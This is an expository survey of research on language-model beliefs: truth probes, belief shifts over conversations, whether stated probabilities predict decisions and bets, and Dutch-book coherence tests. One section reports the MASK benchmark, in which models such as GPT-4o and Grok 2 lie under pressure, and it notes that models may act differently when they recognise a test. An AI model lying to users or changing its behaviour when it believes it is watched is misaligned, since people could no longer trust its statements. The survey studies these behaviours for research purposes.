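It is less clear what the probe detects when it assigns a statement to the third class. A statement about Staakess, unlike one about Mâcon, contains a word the model has never seen, so the probe might be responding to the strange word rather than to missing knowledge. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad accept that further checks are needed on whether their invented statements can stand in for real ignorance. Statements about real but obscure towns would be a harder test.

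### Attention heads and the four criteria

Researchers who want more evidence than a probe's accuracy can test the representation it finds against Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) did so in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, using linear probes on the residual stream and on the outputs of single attention heads. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer adds its results. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. Each layer has many heads, and each head may specialize.

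Large models did well on accuracy. They also did well on use, since pushing the activations along the probe's direction reliably changed what the models did next. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad had found a similar effect with their own probe. Pushing the activations towards "true" rather than away from it changed the probability of a sentence's correct ending more than that of a random ending. The difference was 0.44 standard deviations, compared with 0.16 for the simplest earlier probe. Changing a representation that had no part in producing the output would not have made such a difference.

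Coherence, where the probes of 2023 had failed, was only moderate across the models Mendozza and Søgaard examined. Uniformity depended on the probes' training data, and those trained on diverse statements found directions that held across subjects. Some earlier probes may therefore have failed to generalize because their training sets were narrow, not because the models lacked a common representation.

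The results were most encouraging for single attention heads. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) had already found that probes on the outputs of heads consistently beat probes on whole layers when trained on 4, 8 or 12 datasets. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that their findings fit some standard accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism, which requires only that a state play a basic version of belief's causal role. A philosopher who thinks a believer's credences must be highly coherent could disagree, because the coherence was moderate.

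### Flips in the course of a conversation

These tests all read activations for short, isolated statements. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead tested a truth direction after a conversation and found the flips mentioned earlier. Their main model was the 27-billion-weight version of Gemma 3, Google's family of open models.

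They wrote two kinds of yes-or-no questions. Generic questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", have the same answer whatever the conversation is about. The others were about the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective conscious experiences). They gave the model each question twice, once as if it had answered "Yes" and once as if it had answered "No", and recorded its activations at the answer word. They trained a linear probe on 90% of the generic questions to tell factual answers from non-factual ones.

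To summarize how well the probe separated the two, they used a margin score:

margin = sum over all questions of (score of the factual answer − score of the non-factual answer)

If "No" scores 2 and "Yes" scores −3 for the question about sound, that question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores are swapped, it subtracts 5. A positive margin means that the factual answers lie further along the direction overall, and a negative margin means that the false answers now do.

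In the first test, the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The model complies, agreeing for instance that the Earth is larger than the sun. After three exchanges, the margin for other science questions had turned negative. The probe had probably found something like "the answer that is appropriate here", which is the same as the true answer until someone changes the rules. It is implausible that the game changed Gemma's beliefs about science.

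Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on generic questions asked both with and without the opposite-day prompt. The probe could succeed only by using a direction in the model's activations that marked the factual answer even when the prompt called for the opposite one. This control makes the main results much more credible.

They then replayed two conversations to the model as if it had taken part in them. In one, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness, and in the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The new probe's margin stayed roughly the same for generic questions but became negative for questions about each conversation's topic, so false claims about chakras now fell on the "factual" side. The model's answers changed similarly. Its accuracy on general facts was 99% with no conversation and 95% after either one, but its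 accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 77.8% to zero. On the consciousness questions, where the experimenters counted denials of experience as factual, accuracy fell from 86.4% to 36.4%.

A conversation that Gemma itself produced, with the user's side kept as close as possible to the consciousness script, had a similar effect. Text marked as fiction had much less effect. A science fiction story that the model wrote at the user's request, about a civilization inside the sun, hardly moved the representations. A story about a language model with Gemma's own name becoming conscious moved them somewhat more, but still much less than the conversations had. Among smaller models, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed a weaker version of the flip and the 4-billion-parameter one showed little change, perhaps because it makes less use of context in general.

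Contrast-consistent search did no better. Lampinen and colleagues trained 100 of its probes and kept the 70 that were at least 90% accurate on generic questions asked without a preceding conversation. After a long conversation, many of the 70 scored below chance, even on generic questions.

### A changed belief or a changed role

On one reading of these results, the conversation changed the model's belief. The model came to represent false claims about chakras as factual, answered accordingly, and kept its other opinions, as a person who joined a sect might. The probe had already passed the opposite-day control, so the flip wasn't just the model following an instruction to say false things.

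Lampinen and colleagues prefer a different reading, in which the model represents what its current role would treat as true. Their best evidence is a script in which two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. As Gemma processed the script, its representations switched with the speaker. A person who argues both sides of a question doesn't usually change opinion with every line, and neither speaker had offered evidence that would justify doing so. The effect of the chakra conversation was also partly reversible. The experimenters added one exchange in which the user says that the conversation was an evaluation and asks for a review, and the model criticizes its own answers. The margin then moved a good way back towards the facts.

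The role-play interpretation fits this evidence better, but the model may also have a more stable opinion that doesn't depend on the role. The opposite-day control removed one thing the probe might have been tracking instead of truth. It didn't train the probe to ignore roles, because the training data contained no conversations in which the model spoke as someone with different opinions. A probe trained on such conversations might find a direction that stays stable across roles.

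*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) looks for a model's "default belief", which it defines as what the ordinary helpful assistant says consistently when it has no incentive to lie. To check this, the researchers ask each question five times at a temperature of 1 and drop the questions that the assistant gets wrong. They then have the model play a character who denies the facts, and test whether probes can still recover the assistant's answer. They test eight earlier probes and one of their own, which is trained on elementary facts and on answers that conflict with the model's instructions. The definition makes the question testable, but it does so by excluding the beliefs of any persona other than the assistant.

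*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that a model can represent what a character accepts separately from what is true. One probe distinguished true statements from false ones. Another distinguished claims that people of a past era believed from claims that were false by that era's standards, and its direction was almost at right angles to the first probe's. The truth probe may track how likely or coherent a statement sounds rather than whether it is true, because it was trained on obvious falsehoods, while many beliefs of past eras are false but plausible.

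The choice between the interpretations also depends on which representation the model uses, and Lampinen and colleagues' main experiments can't show this. They read the activations after the model had received an answer, so they couldn't check whether the flipped representation would have caused one. In a separate experiment, they altered activations just before the answer, along a direction that made the model say "yes" more often when there was no earlier conversation. The same change made the model say "yes" less often after the chakra conversation, but worked roughly as intended after the conversation about consciousness.

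## Whether stated beliefs predict what a model does

A hospital might ask a chatbot how likely it is that a patient has heart disease and, in a separate conversation, ask whether to diagnose it. If the stated probability reports the belief behind the chatbot's decision, it should help predict that decision. Researchers can check this from outputs alone, so the method works on closed models whose activations they cannot record. They can also use it to test Herrmann and Levinstein's fourth criterion, that a model must use its beliefs.

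### What a choice reveals beyond the stated probability

In February 2026, Yamin and colleagues turned this idea into a formal test. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, then diagnoses it in 40 of them and clears the other 60. If the stated 30% summed up everything the model knew about their risk, both groups should contain the same share of ill patients. That share need not be 30%, because a model can hold a mistaken belief. But if 20 of the 40 are ill and only 10 of the 60, the choices contain information that the stated probability left out. The first condition is therefore:

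P(ill | stated probability and choice) = P(ill | stated probability)

The second condition is that choices shift in the right direction as the stated probability rises. With only two options, the model should diagnose the disease more often at higher probabilities. Yamin and colleagues also let the model defer, and deferrals could reasonably rise and then fall as the probability increases. They therefore give each option a weight between 0 and 1 that reflects how much better the option is when the patient is ill than when she is healthy. The weights might be 0 for clearing her, 0.5 for deferring and 1 for diagnosing. If a model goes from clearing 80% of patients, deferring on 15% and diagnosing 5% to clearing 20%, deferring on 30% and diagnosing 50%, the average weight rises from 0.125 to 0.65. A model passes if some set of weights makes the average rise with the stated probability whenever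 its choices change. Without this condition, a model that stated random probabilities and made random choices would pass.

A model might fail to maximize utility because it is careless, falls back on a cautious default, or puts an odd value on a missed diagnosis, but none of these would explain why it fails the first condition. Yamin and colleagues proved that an agent whose real belief is the stated probability will meet the condition whatever it values, even if its choices are partly random. Carelessness might lead such an agent to diagnose 40 patients at random, but it would not help the agent pick out the ones who are ill. A model that does pick them out has information about the disease that its stated probability doesn't convey.

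The proof assumes that the agent's preferences depend only on its choice and on whether the patient is ill. A model that diagnosed older patients more readily at the same stated risk could fail the test if its stated risks were too low for older people. Yamin and colleagues count this tendency as part of the model's belief, since outputs alone can't separate the two. Passing both conditions proves less than failing does, because it shows only that nobody could distinguish the model's answers from those of a roughly rational agent who believed what it said, and a skilled deceiver could also pass.

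The researchers tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnoses, with 200 patients for each. Two of the tasks used real records of heart disease and diabetes, and the other two used cases generated from an expert's models of fever and crying in children. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first condition. To measure how much information the stated probabilities left out, the researchers predicted the disease from the stated probability, with and without the model's choice. Adding the choice reduced the squared error by an average of 4.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 5.1% for DeepSeek-R1 and 15.2% for Llama 4 Scout. The reduction was largest for heart disease, at 16.3% across the models. Choices usually moved in the direction the second condition requires. Nine combinations clearly met that condition, six were borderline, and Llama 4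 Scout on fever clearly violated it.

Some of the missing information may have been lost when the model reported its belief. A model might round both 27% and 33% to 30%, or its stated probability might vary by a few points between runs. If its choice is based on a more exact belief, that choice will fail the first condition even though the model reported as well as it could.

### One number behind sixteen answers

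Smolin and Wilder allow for this by treating every answer, including the stated probability, as a noisy measurement of a single hidden number. They used the kidney patients described earlier, 500 moments from games of Werewolf, and 500 comparisons from social-science experiments. In Werewolf, players with secret roles try to work out which of them are werewolves. The model sees what one ordinary player has seen and judges whether another player is a werewolf. In the social-science task, it reads about two versions of a survey experiment and judges whether version A will produce the higher average response.

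Three of the 16 prompts for each case ask how likely the event is, as a number, as one of five ranges and as one of five phrases from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 ask for decisions, such as whether to screen the patient or vote Jamie out. Smolin and Wilder link the hidden number *z*, which lies between 0 and 1, to each decision by a simple formula:

log-odds of acting = α + β × log-odds of *z*

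Each decision prompt has its own α and β, and β must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes action more likely. Stated probabilities scatter around *z*, which keeps *z* on the scale of a probability. After fitting the formula on some cases, the researchers infer *z* in new cases from the three likelihood answers and use it to predict the 13 decisions. They then infer *z* from the decisions and predict the likelihood answers.

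For capable models, the predictions had a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95 across the three domains. Concordance extends the AUROC to answers with more than two possible values, and guessing scores 0.5. The predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variance in the answers. Predictions for weaker models scored much lower. The predictions hardly improved when each case had two hidden numbers instead of one, or when a more flexible curve replaced the formula.

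A single stated probability predicted nearly as well as all the other answers combined. For the best models, it recovered over 90% of the combined answers' predictive performance, measured as the amount by which concordance exceeds 0.5. For example, if the full set of answers reached a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability alone reached 0.87, the share would be 0.37/0.40, or about 93%.

A general tendency to say "yes" about worrying cases might also make the answers agree with each other. The best evidence against this explanation comes from decisions with different break-even points. One prompt tells the model to screen the patient if the probability of kidney disease is at least 33.3%. As explained earlier, the same threshold follows from counting a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, and from a bet that gains two points or loses one. All three prompts should therefore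 lead to the same choice:

| Credence | 33.3% threshold | Expected cost, with a 2:1 error cost | Expected gain from a 2:1 bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | above it: screen | 0.6 if screened, 0.8 if not: screen | 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2: accept |
| 30% | below it: do not screen | 0.7 if screened, 0.6 if not: do not screen | 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1: decline |

Smolin and Wilder estimated the value of *z* at which each model switched. Among the three models they plotted, GPT-5.6 Terra switched closest to the instructed thresholds, Qwen3 32B was further off and Gemma 3 4B was furthest. Weaker models often needed a higher *z* to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form. This could be risk aversion, or it could mean, as Smolin and Wilder suggest, that a weaker model has degrees of belief but doesn't hold them as probabilities that it can apply to any rule.

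For the strongest models, the formula fitted on two domains and two of the three framings also predicted decisions in the remaining domain and framing, with an AUROC close to 1. A general tendency to say "yes" would not explain this, because the predictions depend on where each threshold lies. The first condition of Yamin and colleagues also nearly held, since capable models' decisions gave little further information about the outcome once *z* was known. But this was a weaker version of the test, because the researchers had inferred *z* partly from those same decisions.

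### Beliefs that form while a model reasons

All 16 prompts call for reasoning before the answer, and a model's reasoning varies from run to run. To measure the effect of this variation, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain. They then asked for a probability five times after each piece, which gave 750 answers per model and domain. Differences between the pieces of reasoning typically explained about half of the variance in answers to the same case.

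Decisions followed the same pattern. Answers predicted decisions fairly well when the two came after different pieces of reasoning, and usually better when they came after the same piece. Part of the belief seems to come from the weights, which all instances share, and part from what each instance has already written. So the credence a model states in one conversation can differ from the one it acts on in another, even if both conversations start from the same facts and the model is sincere in each.

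### Bets against the stated belief

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*. They used 366 open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. They first measured each model's credence, both from the probabilities it gave the tokens "T" and "F" and from a number it stated. They then gave the model $100 and the market's probability, and asked it to bet.

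The market put the revenue question at 45.4%. A model with a credence of 60% should therefore bet on "Yes". If it wants as much money as possible on average, it should bet all $100. If it values money logarithmically, so that each doubling is worth the same, the best bet is a fraction of its capital:

fraction to bet = (credence − market probability) / (1 − market probability)

This gives 0.146/0.546, or about $26.70. A model might get the amount wrong only because of poor arithmetic, so Pal and colleagues also checked which side it bet on. Each of the seven models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, bet in line with its elicited belief at most 79% of the time in every setting. The GPT models bet against their elicited beliefs more often than not.

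Most of the models could bet correctly in a simple case. When the event was a fair coin toss and the market gave heads a probability of 25% or 75%, every model except Gemma 2 9B chose the right side each time. The sides the models chose under the two betting goals were also fairly consistent, with a correlation of about 85% to 90%. The bets therefore followed something stable other than the belief that Pal and colleagues had elicited.

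The betting prompt may have supplied some of that guidance. It contained the market's probability, which the models had not seen when they gave their credences. Moving a credence towards that probability doesn't by itself change which side looks better, but it brings the credence closer to the price, so a smaller further change can. The example prompt that Pal and colleagues print also shows only a bet on "Yes", while their coin prompt shows a bet on each side. A model that copied the example would bet on "Yes" under both goals, whatever it believed.

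In their other experiment, Pal and colleagues used conversation instead of money. They recorded whether a model kept its answer to a question after the user replied with a challenge such as "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect". A model that acts on its confidence should keep confident answers more often than doubtful ones. The researchers sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and calculated the rank correlation between confidence and the share of answers kept. The correlation is 1 if the share rises from each group to the next more confident one, and −1 if it falls each time.

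Averaged over four sets of questions, the correlation between a model's confidence in its answers and its tendency to keep them when challenged was 0.84 for GPT-4o but 0.44 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, the result depended heavily on how confidence was measured. On a set of short factual questions, the correlation was 0.64 when confidence was measured by agreement among repeated samples, but −0.89 when it was measured by token probabilities, meaning the model tended to give up the answers it was most confident in. On average, every model kept its right answers more often than its wrong ones, so the models' reactions reflected something related to correctness.

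### Strength, reasoning and the choice of measure

These results conflict partly because the studies measure agreement differently. Suppose a model states probabilities of 40%, 50% and 70% for three patients and accepts the 2:1 bet only for the third. Its decisions follow the order of its stated probabilities, so its concordance is 1. But those probabilities justify accepting all three bets, so it made two errors. A model can therefore be very predictable without acting as its stated probabilities require. This can't explain the whole conflict, because the strongest model that Smolin and Wilder plotted also switched close to the right thresholds.

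Their results improve steadily with the strength of the model, and they used newer models than Pal and colleagues did. But the models' age can't fully explain the difference either. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, did about as well as GPT-5 in the medical tests, while the later Gemini 2.5 Pro bet inconsistently.

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) made a better-controlled comparison in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*. They tested six small Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models on 200 cases from 20 subjects, and each model gave its probability and decision in the same response. In one case, a student has passed none of nine first-year courses. The penalty is 100 for unnecessary support and 1,000 for failing to prevent a dropout, so support is worthwhile if the probability of dropping out is above 100/1,100, or 9.1%.

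When the models answered without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated, and larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. Asking them to reason first lowered the rate to between 5% and 8% in Gemma 4 12B and the two larger Qwen3.5 models, but the smaller models remained much less consistent. The models and problems were the same in both conditions, so the improvement must have come from the reasoning, though only the stronger models could use it well.

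The payoffs also changed the probabilities. When a model answered without reasoning, adding payoffs to the prompt moved its stated probability by roughly 16 to 24 percentage points, after an allowance for random variation, even though the evidence had not changed. The Metaculus bets could have had the same problem. If thinking about money changed a model's belief, its bet might match the new belief and not the one the researchers measured earlier. Yamin and colleagues reduced both kinds of error by training the models on their own earlier probabilities, each paired with the decision it implied. The decisions improved least when the payoffs took a form that was not in the training data.

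Reasoning alone doesn't explain the betting results, because the prompts for stated confidence also let the models analyse the question first. The subject matter may also matter. A Metaculus question gave the models little more than a sentence about the future, whereas Smolin and Wilder supplied a medical profile, a game transcript or the materials of an experiment. With less evidence in the prompt, more of the belief has to come from what the model writes while reasoning, which varies between contexts. The most likely explanation is that model strength and reasoning matter most, and that the price and the wording of the betting prompt made the mismatch worse. Running the Metaculus bets on GPT-5.6 Terra, with the price shown in both prompts, would test this directly.

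### When the next token stands in for the belief

The gap between stated beliefs and behaviour also depends on what researchers count as behaviour. *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?* (Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues, 2024) compared the answers that open models from that year gave to questions with how they would continue a text. Asked for the probability that a fair die lands on 2, the larger models almost always chose 1/6. But when the prompt ended "The die lands on face", the next-token probabilities were uneven and usually favoured 1. In a sentence about a person choosing at random between left and right, Llama 3 70B gave "Left" a much higher probability than "Right". Base models were at least as close to the true probabilities as the post-trained assistants made from them.

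Mondal and colleagues call the next-token probabilities the model's "revealed belief", but these probabilities needn't reflect what the model believes about the die. A model that completes a sentence about a die roll is predicting text, and writers who make up a roll may not choose all six numbers equally often. Similarly, a person who always says "seven" when asked for a random number doesn't believe that seven is more likely to come up. Skewed probabilities would still matter if someone used the model to simulate dice. In a few cases, the models' next-token probabilities were more accurate than their explicit answers. When told that the roll was even, the models gave almost no probability to odd numbers, although many of them answered explicit questions about the same situation wrongly.

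A more recent use of the word "belief" is safer because it makes no claim about the world. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, Sun and Zhang (2026) use language models to simulate shoppers. They define "model belief" as the probabilities of the tokens that name each option. Suppose a price cut raises the probability of choosing Pampers nappies from 0.01 to 0.49. A model that always picks the more likely brand still chooses Huggies, so its choice does not reflect the change. Sun and Zhang prove that the average of these probabilities equals the average choice over many runs, provided that the program samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities. In their experiment, using the probabilities reduced the computation needed by a factor of up to 20.

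This kind of belief predicts behaviour because it is the distribution from which the program draws the choice, and it would do so even if the model had no view about nappies. The standard is stricter for a credence of 40% that a patient is ill, which should predict screening decisions, bets and votes whose wording has nothing in common with the original question.

### Assertions under pressure

A model can have reasons to say what it doesn't believe. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with more than 1,500 examples. It defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, intending someone to accept it as true.

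For most examples, the experimenters first ask the model a neutral question about a fact, such as whether the San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths. They repeat the question three times and, for yes-or-no facts, add two related questions. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief. They also put the model in a situation where the truth is unwelcome, such as writing a press statement for an organization that would prefer the fact to be different. Another language model extracts the claim from each response, and a program compares the claims made in the neutral and pressured settings. The final labels matched human labels in 86.4% of a sample of 150. In about a quarter of the examples, the prompt supplies the fact, and the experimenters assume that the model believes it.

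GPT-4o lied in 44.5% of the examples, Grok 2 in 63% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Models trained with more computation had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest. The experimenters thought the models knew they were lying. They asked GPT-4o, outside its assigned role, whether the answer it had given under pressure was true. Its replies matched their labels in 83.6% of the cases where it had been clearly honest or clearly dishonest.

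A bet against a stated belief makes it less plausible that the model has a stable belief at all. These mismatches could instead be lies, which require a stable belief, and larger models gave consistent answers to the neutral questions more often. But the mismatches could also be role-play, for example when a model plays a vitamin salesman, and comparing the two answers can't show what the model intended. Ren and colleagues rely on the scenario to establish the intention to mislead.

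Newer models have scored much higher on the benchmark. On Scale AI's *MASK* leaderboard in September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning avoided lying in 95.3% of the private examples, compared with 60.1% for GPT-4o. The highest score on Scale Labs' current *MASK* leaderboard is 96.3%. The score counts evasive answers and cases where the model has no belief on the question as not lying, and these make up about 25% to 35% of responses. A model that lied 40 times in 100, was honest 30 times and evaded the question 30 times would score 60%, even though it lied in 40 of the 70 cases where it didn't evade.

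It is less certain whether honesty has improved in models generally. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of one researcher's project, describes results for seven newer models without naming them or giving their scores. Most still fit the old pattern, in which more computation makes models more accurate but not more honest. Two were much more honest than the pattern predicts and also among the most accurate.

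A model may also answer differently if it treats a prompt as a test. Ren and colleagues avoided names like "ABC Company" and "John Doe" because such names suggest an exercise, where nobody will be deceived and a false statement isn't clearly a lie. Recognizing a test could also make a model more careful than it would be in real use. The betting experiments weren't disguised. Smolin and Wilder offered points, and Pal and colleagues told the models that the exercise was for research and that no real money would change hands.

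## Whether a model's probabilities fit together

Suppose a language model gives a 60% chance that a stock will rise tomorrow and, in a separate conversation, a 60% chance that it won't. The two answers can't both be right, whatever happens to the price. Researchers can therefore test credences against each other as well as against behaviour. A set of credences is coherent if a single probability distribution over the possible outcomes could produce all of them. This definition applies to credences elicited by any method, including probes, but only to credences held at the same time, so it doesn't cover how they should change with new evidence.

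### De Finetti's theorem

In 1937 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti connected coherence with betting by treating each credence as the price at which a forecaster will buy or sell a bet. If the forecaster's credence in an event is 0.6, for example, the price of a bet that pays $1 if the event happens is 60 cents. A Dutch book is a set of bets at these prices that makes the forecaster lose money whatever happens. According to de Finetti's theorem, credences in a finite collection of events are coherent exactly when no Dutch book against them exists.

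Half of the theorem is easy to prove. If one distribution produces all the credences, every bet has an expected profit of zero under that distribution, and so does every combination of bets. A combination that won in every outcome would have an expected profit above zero, so none exists. The other half is that if the credences are incoherent, some combination of bets makes a trader a profit in every outcome.

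*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example from a model's forecasts of a stock's next-day return, measured in standard deviations. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The two narrow ranges together make up the wide one, but their probabilities add up to only 0.7833. At prices equal to these probabilities, a trader can buy a third of a unit of the bet on each narrow range, for 0.2611 in total, and sell a third of a unit of the bet on the wide range for 0.2722. If the return falls between −1 and 1, the trader collects a third of a unit on one of the narrow bets and owes the same amount on the wide bet. If the return falls outside that range, no bet pays. Either way, the trader keeps the difference in price, about 0.011.

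Because the profit is the same in every outcome, the test works on questions that nobody can settle yet. Passing it is also little evidence of accuracy, since a forecaster could be certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow and still be coherent.

To score a whole set of forecasts, Andrews and Sarkar look for the most profitable Dutch book. They list the finest outcomes that the events distinguish, and write *b*ᵢ for the trader's stake on event *i* (negative if the trader sells) and *p*ᵢ for the model's probability. Then

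profit in outcome *j* = Σᵢ *b*ᵢ (*M*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ)

where *M*ᵢⱼ is 1 if event *i* happens in outcome *j* and 0 if it doesn't. A linear program, a standard method of optimization, finds the stakes that make the profit in the worst outcome as large as possible. The stakes can total at most one unit, which is why the trader in the example bet in thirds.

This profit also equals the distance from the model's forecasts to the nearest coherent ones, measured by the largest gap on any event. Suppose an opponent chooses the probabilities of the outcomes to minimize the trader's expected profit. By the minimax theorem, the result is the same whichever player moves first. If the opponent moves first, the trader does best by staking the whole unit on the event where the model's probability is furthest from the opponent's, and the expected profit is that gap. So the opponent chooses the coherent probabilities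 that minimize the largest gap. In the example, the smallest adjustment that makes the forecasts coherent raises both narrow probabilities by 0.011 and lowers the wide one by 0.011. The distance is zero only when the forecasts are coherent, which gives the other half of de Finetti's theorem.

### Fifteen models and 100 stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar drew 50 trading dates from late 2025 and two stocks for each date, which gave 100 stock-days. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and defined 14 events, such as a return in one particular range or in either of two. In the basic version, a model saw the stock's returns over the previous 60 days, without the company's name, and gave the probability of one event. Each question went to a fresh instance. Including variations and repeats, the researchers asked 15 models for a total of 365,100 probabilities.

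Incoherence varied about a hundredfold between models. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, was the most coherent, with an average guaranteed profit of 0.0021. Changing its probabilities by about 0.2 percentage points would typically have made them coherent. Mistral Small 3.2 had an average guaranteed profit of 0.199, which corresponds to a change of about 20 points. Rounding can't explain even the smaller profit, because the models gave probabilities to four decimal places.

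The Brier scores, by contrast, ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The more coherent models still tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between the two rankings. Daily returns are very hard to predict, which probably kept the Brier scores close together. Some models' training data extended past the forecast dates, so it may have included some of the outcomes. That could have improved their Brier scores, and a model that had memorized every outcome would also have been coherent.

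The probabilities were more incoherent when the events had more logical connections. Adding events to a set can never lower the guaranteed profit, because a trader can ignore the new bets, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of the same size. Each set had four events about one stock and four about two stocks jointly. In the connected sets, the four joint events together made up one of the single-stock events. For example, they split "stock A falls sharply" into four cases, one for each range stock B could land in. In the other sets, the joint events were scattered. The average guaranteed profit was 0.00097 higher for the connected sets, and 0.0021 higher in a similar test that used two days instead of two stocks.

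Irrelevant remarks had a much larger effect on GPT-OSS-120B. Andrews and Sarkar added one of seven notes from the person requesting the forecast, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way." Most of the notes increased incoherence, by up to about ten times. The largest increases came from a note expressing optimism about the stock and one giving a self-described novice's gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. The same note accompanied all 14 questions, so the answers should still have fit together even if the model reasonably took someone's optimism as weak evidence. Useful information didn't always help. Telling the model how often past returns had fallen in each range made it more coherent, but a news headline about the company made it less so.

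### Probability identities and arbitrage in 2024

One early test of coherence used sums that should equal zero. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024), Zhu and Griffiths gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two LLaMA-2 models 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather on a random day in England. The models judged each event and its combinations with the other separately. For any coherent forecaster,

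P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

All four models showed a pattern also seen in experiments with people. Sums with as many plus signs as minus signs came out close to zero, while sums with extra plus signs were too high. Zhu and Griffiths suggest that the answers may come from a coherent set of probabilities, each pulled towards 0.5. For example, if the underlying values in the second sum are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.7, and a model reports 0.8 times each value plus 0.1, it states 0.50, 0.26 and 0.66, and the sum is 0.10 instead of 0. In the first sum, the added tenths would cancel. The researchers acknowledge that a theory in which random noise corrupts the judgments predicts the same pattern.

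Later in 2024, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues) applied ten checks to forecasting questions, again measuring inconsistency by a trader's guaranteed profit. A model failed a check if its answers were at least as inconsistent as giving an event a 50% chance and its negation 60%. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed the negation check on 58% of questions from prediction markets.

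The checks varied widely in how well they predicted accuracy. The best predictor was the check that P(A) × P(B given A) equals P(A and B). Across forecasters, the size of the violations correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on prediction-market questions and 0.71 on questions made from news articles. For the negation check, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. A forecaster can pass that check by answering 50% every time, so passing it is weak evidence of skill.

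Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve GPT-4o-mini's forecasts by replacing inconsistent answers with the consistent ones that the trader would use. The new forecasts were more consistent on the checks used to adjust them, but they weren't reliably more consistent on other checks or more accurate. The adjustment improves the combined score of a group of related forecasts whatever the outcome, but the system kept only the adjusted answer to the original question, which can get worse even when the combined score improves.

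### The law of total probability

Much of the work from 2026 tests a rule that connects a question about a whole with questions about its parts:

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X given z)

The values of *z* must cover every case without overlapping. If 40% of a population is under 35, and 70% of that group and 50% of everyone else support a policy, its overall support must be 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 58%.

In *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026) divided populations into smaller and smaller groups and compared models' direct estimates for the whole population with estimates rebuilt from the groups. They found widespread mismatches between the two in leading models. When the models answered as members of a population, the rebuilt estimates often matched data from real people better than the direct ones did, a pattern the researchers call the macro fallacy. The models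 seemed to have information about the groups that they didn't use when answering about the whole population.

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested the rule on cases where a model has to infer *z* from evidence. In one case, three sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and the prompt describes their track records. This evidence implies a 0.258 chance that one of the sources, a newspaper, is careful. The chance of closure is 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall chance is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Each model estimated all these probabilities in separate conversations.

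GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 came within 2 percentage points of satisfying the rule on average. Five other models did worse, mostly on cases that described probabilities in words like "usually" or that joined several claims. Within each model, the average error was roughly two to five times larger where the direct answer and the rebuilt one clearly disagreed than where they nearly matched, so disagreement helped to identify bad answers. Some of this difference is unavoidable, since two answers far apart can't both be close to the truth. Longer reasoning on the same question didn't make a model more coherent, although reasoning had made some small models' decisions fit their stated probabilities much better.

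### Random variation, wording or no single distribution

A model's answers may fail to fit together because they vary at random from run to run. They may also depend on wording and other details that should make no difference. Or the model may work out each answer separately, with no single probability distribution behind them to make them agree.

Averaging repeated answers to the same prompt removes only random variation. Suppose a model gives an event and its negation 0.55 each in one run and 0.45 each in the next. The averages are 0.5 and 0.5, which is coherent. If it gives 0.55 to both in every run, the averages still add up to 1.1. In Andrews and Sarkar's experiment, 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical across five runs, so averaging helped only slightly.

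*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) reports a similar result for Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text. The study used 160 cases in which exactly one of three labels was correct. The sum of Jev's probabilities for "the label is X" and "the label is not X" differed from 1 by an average of 0.064. Random variation between runs would account for only 0.013, and averaging two runs reduced the difference only to 0.063.

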